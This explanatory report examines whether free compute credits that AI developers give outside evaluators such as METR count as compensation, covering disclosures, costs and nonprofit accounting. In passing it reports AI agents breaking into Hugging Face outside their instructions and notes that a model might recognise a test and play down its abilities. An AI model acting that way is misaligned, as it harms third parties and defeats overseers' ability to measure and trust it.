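# Whether Free Compute Credits from AI Developers Count as Compensation to Third-Party Evaluators

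## What do outside AI evaluators receive from the companies they assess?

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review the safety practices of the companies that build them. Some take no money from the developers they assess but use large amounts of the developers' models for free. A prominent example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR states on its website that it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, and directly below names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have provided "access and tokens". A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and developers charge for the use of their models by the token.

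The free compute credits that developers give evaluators can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that let METR use one developer's public models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that METR had received for free (METR, 2026).

OpenAI uses the word "compensation" more broadly than METR does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes how the company works with outside assessors, counts both direct payment and API credits (an allowance for using models through a programming interface) as compensation. A developer may therefore regard something as pay when an evaluator does not. Judging between the two views requires knowing what the developer provides and what the evaluator does with it.

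### Why testing uses so many tokens

An evaluator typically gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside evaluation is meant to confirm a company's own safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the company's expertise. Some of this work needs little computing. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models, the reviewers examined its methods and results without repeating the experiments.

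Simple tests are cheap too. Staff of Iterate.ai, a company that sells enterprise AI systems, measured eleven systems from other suppliers for *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for comparing such systems. Iterate.ai paid the full cost of $245.99, and no supplier contributed credits or early access.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The software around the model typically resends the whole transcript at every step, so the total number of tokens the model processes grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds *k* tokens to the transcript, the model processes *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the finished transcript holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 10.1 million.

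One run also settles little. The same input can produce different outputs by plain chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so evaluators have to repeat their tests, and repeat them again when the developer updates the model. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks, runs each six times and pays $5 per million tokens:

100 tasks × 6 runs × 10.1 million tokens × $5 per million tokens = $30,300

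Every input here is an illustrative assumption, and the price is not any developer's current list price. Developers often charge less for text that the model has already processed. If the repeated text cost a tenth of the full price, the same round of tests would cost about $3,600. The cost could also be higher than estimated, because the calculation covers one model in one configuration, leaves out failed runs and comparisons with older models, and prices all tokens the same, although developers usually charge more for those the model writes.

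At the undiscounted price, the credits lost in the METR theft would have paid for about twenty such rounds. That figure reflects how much the key allowed the attackers to spend, not how much METR itself used. The reasons METR gave for missing the theft are more informative about its own use. Its staff were used to running experiments with large volumes of tokens, the free supply had no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way to set one on keys of that kind. A free allowance of this sort is closer to an open account that someone else pays than to a voucher for a fixed sum.

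### What the support consists of

Developers give evaluators other support besides credits. Each form of support can be classified by whether the evaluator could have bought it elsewhere and whether it has any use besides assessing the company that gave it. If the support has a market price, an outsider can estimate the expense it saves the evaluator. Support that has other uses helps the organisation as a whole, not just with one assessment.

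| Form of support | Could an evaluator buy it on the open market? | Is it useful for anything except assessing the giver? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash fee | It is already money | Yes, for anything |
| Credits for public models | Yes | Yes, for research, software work and analysis |
| Raised rate limits | In part; large customers can usually obtain them | Yes, where they cover public models |
| Access to unreleased models | No | Very little |
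| Safeguards off, or reasoning visible | Generally no | Some research use, under tight restrictions |
| Staff time, office space and internal systems | Desks and laptops, yes; the company's staff and records, no | Very little |

Cash is the easiest form of compensation to recognise. The evaluator Apollo Research generally asks clients for a fair market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it explains that it refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and, outside its evaluation contracts, any grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, though it reports that some decline it, and it also rules out payment that depends on results.

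Credits for public models are the closest to cash because anyone can buy the same service and they are useful well beyond the assessment. METR uses its free tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Agents can write an evaluator's software and sort through its test results, whichever company's model it is testing. The attackers who stole METR's key used it for three weeks, though they presumably had no interest in AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* treats the sum as commercial value, not as a direct financial loss.

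Credits are still less useful than money because they buy only the giver's services and the giver can stop supplying them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in its framework for analysing who controls the resources behind an evaluation. It classes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the evaluator controls the money for the funded period, and credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. A $100,000 grant and $100,000 in developer credits might pay for the same tests this month, but the evaluator can plan next year's work more safely with the grant.

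Rate limits are caps on how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. The value of a higher limit depends on how long the evaluator has for testing. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but received four. An evaluator would need to process about a million tokens a minute, day and night, to finish the illustrative round of tests above in four days. With a lower cap, it could have ample credits and still not finish. Raising the cap costs the evaluator nothing and may determine how much testing it can do.

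Access to unreleased models is not sold, so there is no market price to value it by. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. An evaluator can do little with a checkpoint except study it, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential and require the company's approval before publication. The evaluator gains the chance to produce findings that nobody without access could produce, which helps its reputation and perhaps its fundraising.

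Developers also give some evaluators access that customers usually lack. Safeguards, which make a public model refuse dangerous requests, can hide its capabilities from testers, so OpenAI let organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety test models both with and without them. Other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes before its answer and that developers often conceal from customers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that a model that produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies could recognise a test and decide to play down its abilities, and an evaluator who sees only the reply would not know. This kind of access is closer to a requirement for testing properly than to a reward.

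METR's security rules put keys to ordinary public models in one category and keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without safeguards in a more sensitive one. The stolen key was in the ordinary category. Special access evidently has value to outsiders too, since the people who attacked METR a second time, in May 2026, seemed to want money and may have been after frontier models. Restrictions on the use of such access, more than a lack of demand, keep it from circulating.

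The newest form of support is access to the developer's staff and offices. In an embedded assessment, evaluators have roughly the access of an employee and usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Hardware such as a laptop has a market price, but interviews with Anthropic's engineers are not for sale, even though they take up the engineers' working hours.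 The arrangement therefore uses the developer's resources but gives the evaluator little that it could spend elsewhere.

Reporting templates do not always make clear where evaluators should list free compute credits. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed format for describing AI audits, puts compensation under integrity, with conflicts of interest, and computing resources under a separate heading, with the level of access. Free credits could reasonably go under either heading, so a reader who checks only the compensation entry might miss them.

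### Who the evaluators are

Some nonprofits, such as METR, rely mainly on grants and gifts. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Other evaluators, including Apollo Research and Faculty, sell their services. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has begun working with Anthropic. Governments also run their own institutes. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the network's ten members, which include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

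Neither legal form nor funding model guarantees independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside review of AI companies, would allow both nonprofit and for-profit auditors, provided they are independent of the company. But free credits matter differently to each kind of evaluator. A commercial firm can add tokens to its invoice, and a government institute can ask for a larger budget. A nonprofit that charges nothing has to raise the money from donors, accept free tokens, or run fewer tests.

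### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if her report is fair, so pointing out the conflict does not accuse her of anything.

Such interests need not be financial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on officially designated assessors of AI systems, adds political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify and contain. For financial conflicts, it recommends disclosure and recusal (standing aside from the decision). Recusal works when one assessor owns shares in the company, because a colleague can take over. It works poorly for free credits if the whole organisation relies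 on them, because every colleague is affected and the organisation would have to stand aside, leaving the assessment undone.

NPR quotes METR's disclosure that work with nonpublic models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure does not establish that METR softened any particular finding.

An evaluator is independent in fact if nothing improper influences its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would believe so. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. Because outsiders cannot inspect an evaluator's motives, rules tend to rely on observable circumstances. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, treats revenue from a client as material when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence.

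The definition of independent evaluation in Adan and colleagues covers more than money. Evaluators must be able to exercise judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the infrastructure for the tests. When an evaluator uses free credits, the developer is often also the infrastructure provider.

### Why the question arose in autumn 2026

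CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes independent evaluation as a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until late summer. Evaluators became more prominent after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, and METR helped investigate in July and August. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and President Trump's voluntary accord with leading AI companies called for independent outside review. Neither the pledges nor the accord settled who would pay, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money".

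The findings also became more consequential. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR based the estimate on employee interviews and on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks, and published it while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the report carried by NDTV, says both that METR takes no compensation and that AI companies supply it with access and tokens.

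Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes it for covering staff who currently work for the developer but not those who recently did or have a job offer pending. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the influence of future access on present findings. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator fears that the company will never invite him back unless his report is glowing.

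## What have evaluators and AI companies disclosed about free credits?

METR and OpenAI have both publicly acknowledged free credits, but neither has disclosed their total value. Two dollar figures are public, both from unusual events. Infosecurity Magazine reported that thieves spent roughly $600,000 in free credits on a METR account, and an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 involved about $400,000 in credits. Neither figure shows how many credits a normal year of testing uses.

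### How METR's wording has changed

METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to its *Updates* page. After the name change, METR said on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it some kinds of non-public access and had "provided compute credits to support evaluation research". It did not claim to audit anyone at the time. It described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and said it had no right to share the findings outside the companies.

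In a later appeal for donations, METR said it had not accepted payment from frontier AI labs (the companies that build the most capable models) for running evaluations. But it warned donors that it was not immune from conflicting incentives, and gave free model access as an example. Labs provided this access for METR's evaluations, and several also provided it continuously for research, whether or not METR was running an evaluation.

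At the time of the appeal, METR was also open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts but has kept the free access. One possible reason is that another donor can replace an employee's gift, whereas only the developer can supply access to an unreleased model. That reason does not apply to credits for public models, which METR could buy.

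By October 2026, METR was using the word "compensation". On 23 October, its statement that it did not accept compensation appeared on its homepage above a list of 22 risk assessments, the oldest from March 2023. METR had labelled 19 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three dealt with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families that anyone can download and run.

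These labels show whether the assessed company cooperated, but not who supplied the tokens. METR uses free tokens for engineering as well as testing, so it could have built or analysed its DeepSeek tests with credits from one of DeepSeek's American competitors. The label "No company involvement" would still have fairly described DeepSeek's part in the work.

The same homepage named the suppliers in two places, and the lists differed. One gave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples, and the other gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Together they include six companies that have provided access and tokens at some time, but neither list shows which of them still do or which provides the most.

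On 16 November, METR's homepage still listed the five companies and their "access and tokens", but no longer had the sentence about compensation. Much else on the page had also changed, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Eight days later, the About page had a statement covering the whole organisation, in which METR wrote that it had not accepted funding from AI companies, "though we make use of significant free tokens". This is the most informative of METR's statements because it puts the exception in the same sentence as the rule.

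Across the appeal and the About page, METR used three terms with different scopes. A promise to take no *payment for running evaluations* would still let METR accept an unrestricted gift from a company. A promise to take no *compensation* for risk assessments is also limited to particular work, but the word can include things other than money. *Funding* covers the whole organisation, though it is unclear whether a free service counts as funding. None of the statements is false if METR means money. A reader who takes "compensation" to include more than money needs the sentence about tokens to understand the one about compensation.

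METR's About page also summarises its conflict-of-interest policy, which commits METR to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. Disclosure in a report is more useful than disclosure on a website, because people who read the report may never look up who supports METR. The summary does not mention tokens, which METR discusses under partnerships and funding. The commitment to disclose covers free credits only if METR regards them as an unmitigated conflict. It has come close to saying so at least once, in the disclosure about cordial relationships that NPR quoted.

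Some details of the support may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and includes lab relationships and funding among the information that METR sorts into them. An organisation that holds companies' secrets needs such rules, but if a figure is missing, METR may have classified it, promised a company not to publish it, or never added it up.

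In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The $400,000 in credits for the OpenAI investigation is about 0.6% of that, which suggests that METR could have paid for that investigation itself. The comparison is rough, since donors may pay out their commitments over several years and METR receives tokens for much other work.

### What OpenAI calls compensation

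OpenAI's broader use of "compensation" dates from November 2025, when it counted "subsidizing model use costs" as compensation alongside direct payment. OpenAI says it offers compensation because the field of outside assessment should be well funded and sustainable. It does not name the assessors that decline. If METR is one of them, it has declined only the direct payment, which is just part of what OpenAI counts as compensation.

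Because the definition includes credits, OpenAI's statement that it offers compensation to all its assessors would be true even if it offered some of them credits and no money. An assessor that needs money for salaries couldn't tell from the statement whether it would be offered any.

OpenAI's definition also describes only support for third-party assessments and does not address credits that a researcher receives for unrelated work. It might not cover the continuing free access, available between evaluations, that METR described to donors. Applying the definition to a particular evaluator would require knowing how the evaluator divides its tokens between assessments and other uses.

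An assessor may not be allowed to disclose the free credits it receives. OpenAI has released illustrative excerpts from its contracts with assessors, one of which treats "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. If a contract with that clause also set out a credit allowance, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to disclose it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and readers will already have used the assessment.

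These are excerpts, and OpenAI does not claim that every assessor signs the same terms. Still, the excerpts show that disclosure is partly the developer's responsibility, because an evaluator can adopt a policy of publishing the support it receives and then sign a contract that prevents it from following that policy.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

The clearest example of evaluators accepting free credits but refusing payment is the investigation that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to examine what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

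The investigators state in their first paragraph that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI initially allowed them two days, then invited them back twice. They state just as early that their work mostly covered events between 7 and 13 July, and left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat.

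Wijk and colleagues write that "per our standard policy, we did not take payment from OpenAI", and attach a footnote. The main text at that point does not mention credits or their value. A few paragraphs later, they thank OpenAI's staff and say that the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and provided "unusually high rate limits" so that the investigators could analyse the material quickly. Readers who know how developers charge for models will infer that the investigators used a great many tokens, but other readers probably will not, and the phrase "rate limits" does not show who paid.

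The investigation used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI API credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which cites TIME for the detail that OpenAI provided them free. That is about $67,000 for each of the six days on site, although some of the analysis may have taken place elsewhere. The credits paid for one of OpenAI's own models to read the records, which raises a separate question about the reliability of the findings.

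The Next Web does not say how the figure was calculated, or whether the credits went to METR, to Redwood or to accounts that OpenAI set up for the visit. Who received the credits affects which organization should record them in its finances. The outlet calls the work a METR investigation and says that Greenblatt wrote the report for METR, but he was at Redwood at the time. By late November, METR listed him among its technical staff.

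The Next Web concludes that "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company", while the investigators say they took no payment. Both descriptions fit the facts, because OpenAI gave the investigators no money but bore the largest expense that anyone has quantified. They disagree about whether a company that supplies the computing for an inquiry has funded it. If the report had given the source and value of the credits next to its statement about payment, readers could have decided for themselves.

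The report is much more explicit about editorial control. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the engagement at a high level, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe what was missing. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

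OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many reports go through this kind of review without disclosing it. The disclosure is useful to sceptical readers because a change of emphasis can alter the impression a report gives without changing any facts. It is also incomplete, because outsiders cannot compare the drafts. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

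Before the work began, the investigators secured agreement that they could describe its terms. Under a clause like the one in OpenAI's published excerpts, they might otherwise have needed separate approval to reveal even that OpenAI had redaction rights. An evaluator could do the same for credits by making permission to publish their value a condition of starting.

### Terms announced in autumn 2026

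On 16 November 2026, OpenAI made further agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research labs that study how models behave and what goes on inside them. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI said it would give Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". For METR, it referred to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements".

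OpenAI, which bears the cost, discloses in the quoted terms that it supplies the computing for at least two assessments, and says what those assessments are about. The terms do not give the computing's value, mention a fee, or explain what happens if an assessor needs more than OpenAI had planned for. That last question would have been important in the Hugging Face case.

The conditions are easier to find than the amounts. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's first engagement lasts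 six weeks, and thezvi notes that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

Goodfire's specialists will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI has grouped a supplier with several evaluators as independent assessors, and a reader would need to know about fees to tell them apart.

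Mother Jones criticises the whole arrangement, arguing that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors see and whom they meet, and that it sets different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit is no reason to dismiss the criticism, much of which rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves. The notice is also a good example of disclosure because it appears in the article it concerns and names the interest.

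Anthropic's agreement with METR leaves the company less control over publication. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report from October, describes three levels of outside assessment. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

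UA.News gives no value for the laptops, office space and internal tools that METR receives. Most readers would learn less about METR's position from a dollar figure for six desks than from the fact that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing. The amount matters more for API credits, which have uses beyond the assessment.

Evaluators sometimes disclose limits they set for themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions and asks for clearer future standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Without that note, a reader who wanted to know which company was safest would not have known that METR had tried to avoid such comparisons, and could not have learned it from a list of METR's funders.

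### Apollo Research and Epoch AI

Apollo Research charges for its work, at least until the field develops a better way to pay evaluators, so it has less need than METR to define compensation. It also bars staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. Its published norms do not mention credits. Free credits for general research look similar to the grants that Apollo refuses outside its evaluation contracts, but a company could equally describe them as a standard benefit for researchers.

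Credits or something like them can also be part of a contract, as in the OpenAI agreement, under which OpenAI is supplying Apollo with computing for the tests. If Apollo is also charging its usual fee, it receives both forms of what OpenAI calls compensation. Apollo's policy allows this as long as neither depends on the outcome. A fee is easier to interpret than free tokens because readers understand that a paid evaluator has a client. However, Apollo does not publish its prices in these norms, so readers can't tell from them how much it is paid.

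Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), publishes more figures than METR or Apollo. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, most with a date and an exact amount. The largest is $22,732,096 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, so donors as well as developers can fund an evaluator's tokens.

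The list is far less precise for companies. Epoch names each client, the year and the project, but gives no amounts. OpenAI has three entries, xAI and Google DeepMind are listed for model evaluations, and METR is listed because Epoch built a software engineering benchmark for it. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its partners. The public can therefore learn exactly how much a foundation gave Epoch but not how much OpenAI paid it, although OpenAI's payments matter more to whether Epoch can evaluate OpenAI impartially.

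One of the OpenAI entries is for developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch released it in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark. Epoch later said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder for the freedom to do so. Some contributors had also not known that OpenAI had access to many of the problems.

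The support in that case was cash, and the developer's access to the test was at least as much of a concern as the money. Epoch disclosed the funding only after people had contributed problems and formed a view of the benchmark. A confidentiality clause made the delay possible, and OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain a clause that could also delay disclosure of an assessor's free credits.

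Epoch AI now commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry", which covers both parts of the FrontierMath arrangement. API credits might count as sponsorship, but a reader would not know to expect them under that heading, and the funders page has no category for in-kind support. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, an interest that many organisations would leave out.

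The table compares what the public can learn about each arrangement from the organisations themselves or, where it says so, from the press.

| Arrangement | Source | Amount | Use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's free tokens in general | Six companies named across its web pages | "Significant"; no figure | Evaluations, research and engineering | Not stated alongside the tokens |
| Investigation by Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | About $400,000, according to The Next Web | Analysing records of the incident | Redaction rights and OpenAI's other feedback described in the report |
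| OpenAI's support for assessors in general | OpenAI | No figure | Third-party assessments | Payment never depends on results; contract excerpts published |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, as described by UA.News | Anthropic | No figure | Assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | Removals limited to narrow categories; no right to block publication |
| Apollo Research's paid work | Its clients; OpenAI also supplies computing, as thezvi quotes | "Fair market value"; no figure | Evaluations under contract | No pay that depends on the outcome; redaction terms published for the OpenAI work |
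| Epoch AI's donations | Donors of $70,000 or more named | Exact for most | General support or a named project | Not stated for each gift |
| Epoch AI's work for companies | Clients named, though small engagements may be left out | No figure | Project named for each | Seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes |

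## How are free credits classified and valued in accounts and tax filings?

An evaluator may have recorded a value for its free credits even if it hasn't published one. Nonprofits in the United States can report non-cash gifts in their accounts and in their annual tax returns, which are public. Whether free credits appear in either depends on what the developer receives in exchange and, for the tax return, on whether a credit counts as property or a service.

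### Contribution or exchange

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules that most American nonprofits follow. Its rules on nonprofit revenue, Topic 958-605, distinguish contributions from exchanges. BDO's *FASB Clarifies and Improves Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contributions Accounting* describes a contribution as voluntary and non-reciprocal, and an exchange as a trade of items of "commensurate value" (roughly equal worth). For example, a foundation's grant for general research is usually a contribution, while a company's fee for a report it commissioned is an exchange.

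Nonprofits used to distinguish contributions from exchanges in different ways, so in June 2018 the FASB issued ASU 2018-08 to make their treatment more consistent. The main question is who benefits, according to KSM's *FASB Clarifies Scope and Accounting Guidance for Contributions Received and Contributions Made*. If the party supplying the resources gets commensurate value back, the transfer is an exchange. Benefits to society and the satisfaction of being a donor do not count as value received by the supplier. The supplier's type of organisation does not matter either, so a company can make a contribution just as a foundation can.

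Some contributions are conditional, meaning that the nonprofit must meet a stated requirement and the giver can keep or take back the gift if it does not. For example, a developer might promise an evaluator $100,000 in credits only if the evaluator passes a security audit. The evaluator would not record the credits as income until it passed.

The continuing free research access that Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* is a contribution from the developer if METR owes nothing in return and publishes what it learns. METR would normally record the value of the tokens as it used them, because a developer that can end the arrangement at any time has not promised a fixed amount.

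Credits for a particular evaluation are harder to classify. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues answered a set list of seven questions and gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 excerpts from its models' reasoning. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. A consulting firm would charge for such work, which suggests an exchange. But the investigators also published their findings, and that public benefit points towards a contribution. Accountants can split a transfer into part gift and part exchange, but here they would first have to price the private report.

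METR might also have no income to record from the credits. Under the FASB's rules for ordinary contracts, a firm counts materials that a client supplies for a job as income only if it gains control of them. An electrician, for example, doesn't record the homeowner's electricity as pay. If the investigators could spend OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's incident, the credits look more like that electricity than like a fee. Recording no income seems the most natural treatment when an evaluator can use credits for only one assessment, while credits for general research are contributions.

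The classification affects where a reader should look for the support, but it does not settle whether the support could influence the evaluator. A contribution appears as a gift, a payment in kind appears as earned revenue, and materials supplied for the job may not appear anywhere. FEI Daily's *Financial Reporting and Regulatory Update* notes that ASU 2018-08 also covers businesses that make contributions, so the developer has to classify the transfer too.

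### What the accounts should show

If free credits are a contribution, a second update, ASU 2020-07, governs how a nonprofit presents them. It applies to gifts of "nonfinancial assets". Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Not-for-Profit Entities’ Presentation* lists the use of facilities or utilities, intangible assets and services among these. Free computing resembles all three but is perhaps closest to a utility, since the evaluator uses someone else's equipment and a meter records how much.

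Whether credits are classed as a donated service or a utility matters a little, because the FASB's rules count donated services only in some circumstances, such as when the work needs specialised skills that the nonprofit would otherwise have to buy. Those rules are meant for work done by people such as accountants and carpenters. A nonprofit that treats credits as a utility doesn't have to decide whether a language model has specialised skills.

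Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Presentation and Disclosure Requirements in ASU 2020-07 for Gifts-in-Kind* says that a nonprofit must show gifts in kind on their own line, apart from cash, and break them down by type. Notes to the accounts must explain how the nonprofit valued each type, whether it used or sold the gifts, and any restrictions the donors imposed. The requirements took effect for financial years beginning after 15 June 2021, so they cover METR's 2024 accounts. They did not change which gifts a nonprofit must record or how it measures them.

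Disclosing gifts in kind takes little space in a charity's accounts. The CIA Officers Memorial Foundation, an unrelated charity, reported $3,581,555 in grants and contributions for 2025 and, on the next line, $278,438 in contributed nonfinancial assets. Gifts in kind therefore made up about 7% of the two combined. A similar line in an evaluator's accounts, with a note naming compute credits as the type of gift, would give outsiders much of the information they now have to guess.

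Credits that an evaluator uses within the year add the same amount to its income and its expenses, so leaving out $400,000 of them would not change its surplus. The omission would make the organisation look smaller and less reliant on gifts in kind than it was.

### Property or service on the tax return

Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has different rules for gifts in kind from those used in the accounts. Filers include donated property in their contributions and state the non-cash amount separately. If that amount exceeds $25,000, they also complete Schedule M, which lists the types of property and how the organisation valued them. The IRS's instructions exclude donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities from contributions.

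The distinction can produce odd results with computing. If a company gives an evaluator a $400,000 server, the evaluator reports a $400,000 contribution. If the company instead keeps the server and lets the evaluator run the same tests on it for free, the evaluator reports no contribution.

Credits can be described as property or as a service. A prepaid balance of $50,000 resembles a gift card, which is property. It has a fixed value and lasts until the holder spends it or it expires. But it also resembles a service, because the holder usually can't resell it and it is worth something only when the developer runs a model on its own machines. The argument for calling credits a service is stronger when there is no balance, as seems to have been the case with the uncapped METR key that thieves stole in March 2026. An evaluator in that position could reasonably leave the tokens out of the contributions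 it reports.

Donated services can still appear in a tax return. Organisations with audited accounts use Schedule D to reconcile those accounts with the return, and the schedule has a line for donated services and use of facilities. Filers may also mention such support when they describe their achievements. They would not have to name the developer in either place, and the public copies of a charity's return generally leave out donors' names. Even if a gift of credits is fully reported, the public might therefore learn how much an evaluator received but not from whom.

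### METR's 2024 return

METR's tax return for 2024 lists contributions of $13,603,035 and total revenue of $13,639,155, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax data. The other $36,120 was investment income. METR spent $8,234,524, leaving a surplus of $5,404,631.

These figures have no entry for compute credits. This is weak evidence of how METR treated them, because the summary has no separate line for non-cash gifts. The $13.6 million could include credits that METR classed as property, or exclude credits that it classed as a service.

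The summary shows $0 in program service revenue, which is the money or other value an organisation earns by doing its work for others. METR would have included free credits there if it had reported them as payment for its evaluations, so it did not treat them as earnings on its 2024 return. This is consistent with its public position that it takes no payment.

Audited accounts would be more informative, because their rules on gifts in kind cover credits whether they are property or services. ProPublica shows no audit for METR, but it carries audits only for nonprofits that spend at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year. California generally requires charities with revenue of $2 million or more to have their accounts audited and to let the public inspect them, so METR should have audited accounts for 2024, though it does not appear to have put them online.

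FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, makes its finances easier to find by posting its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on a page headed *We are committed to transparency*. It charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies, so its returns are likely to include program service revenue, the line on which METR reported nothing.

### Three values for the same credits

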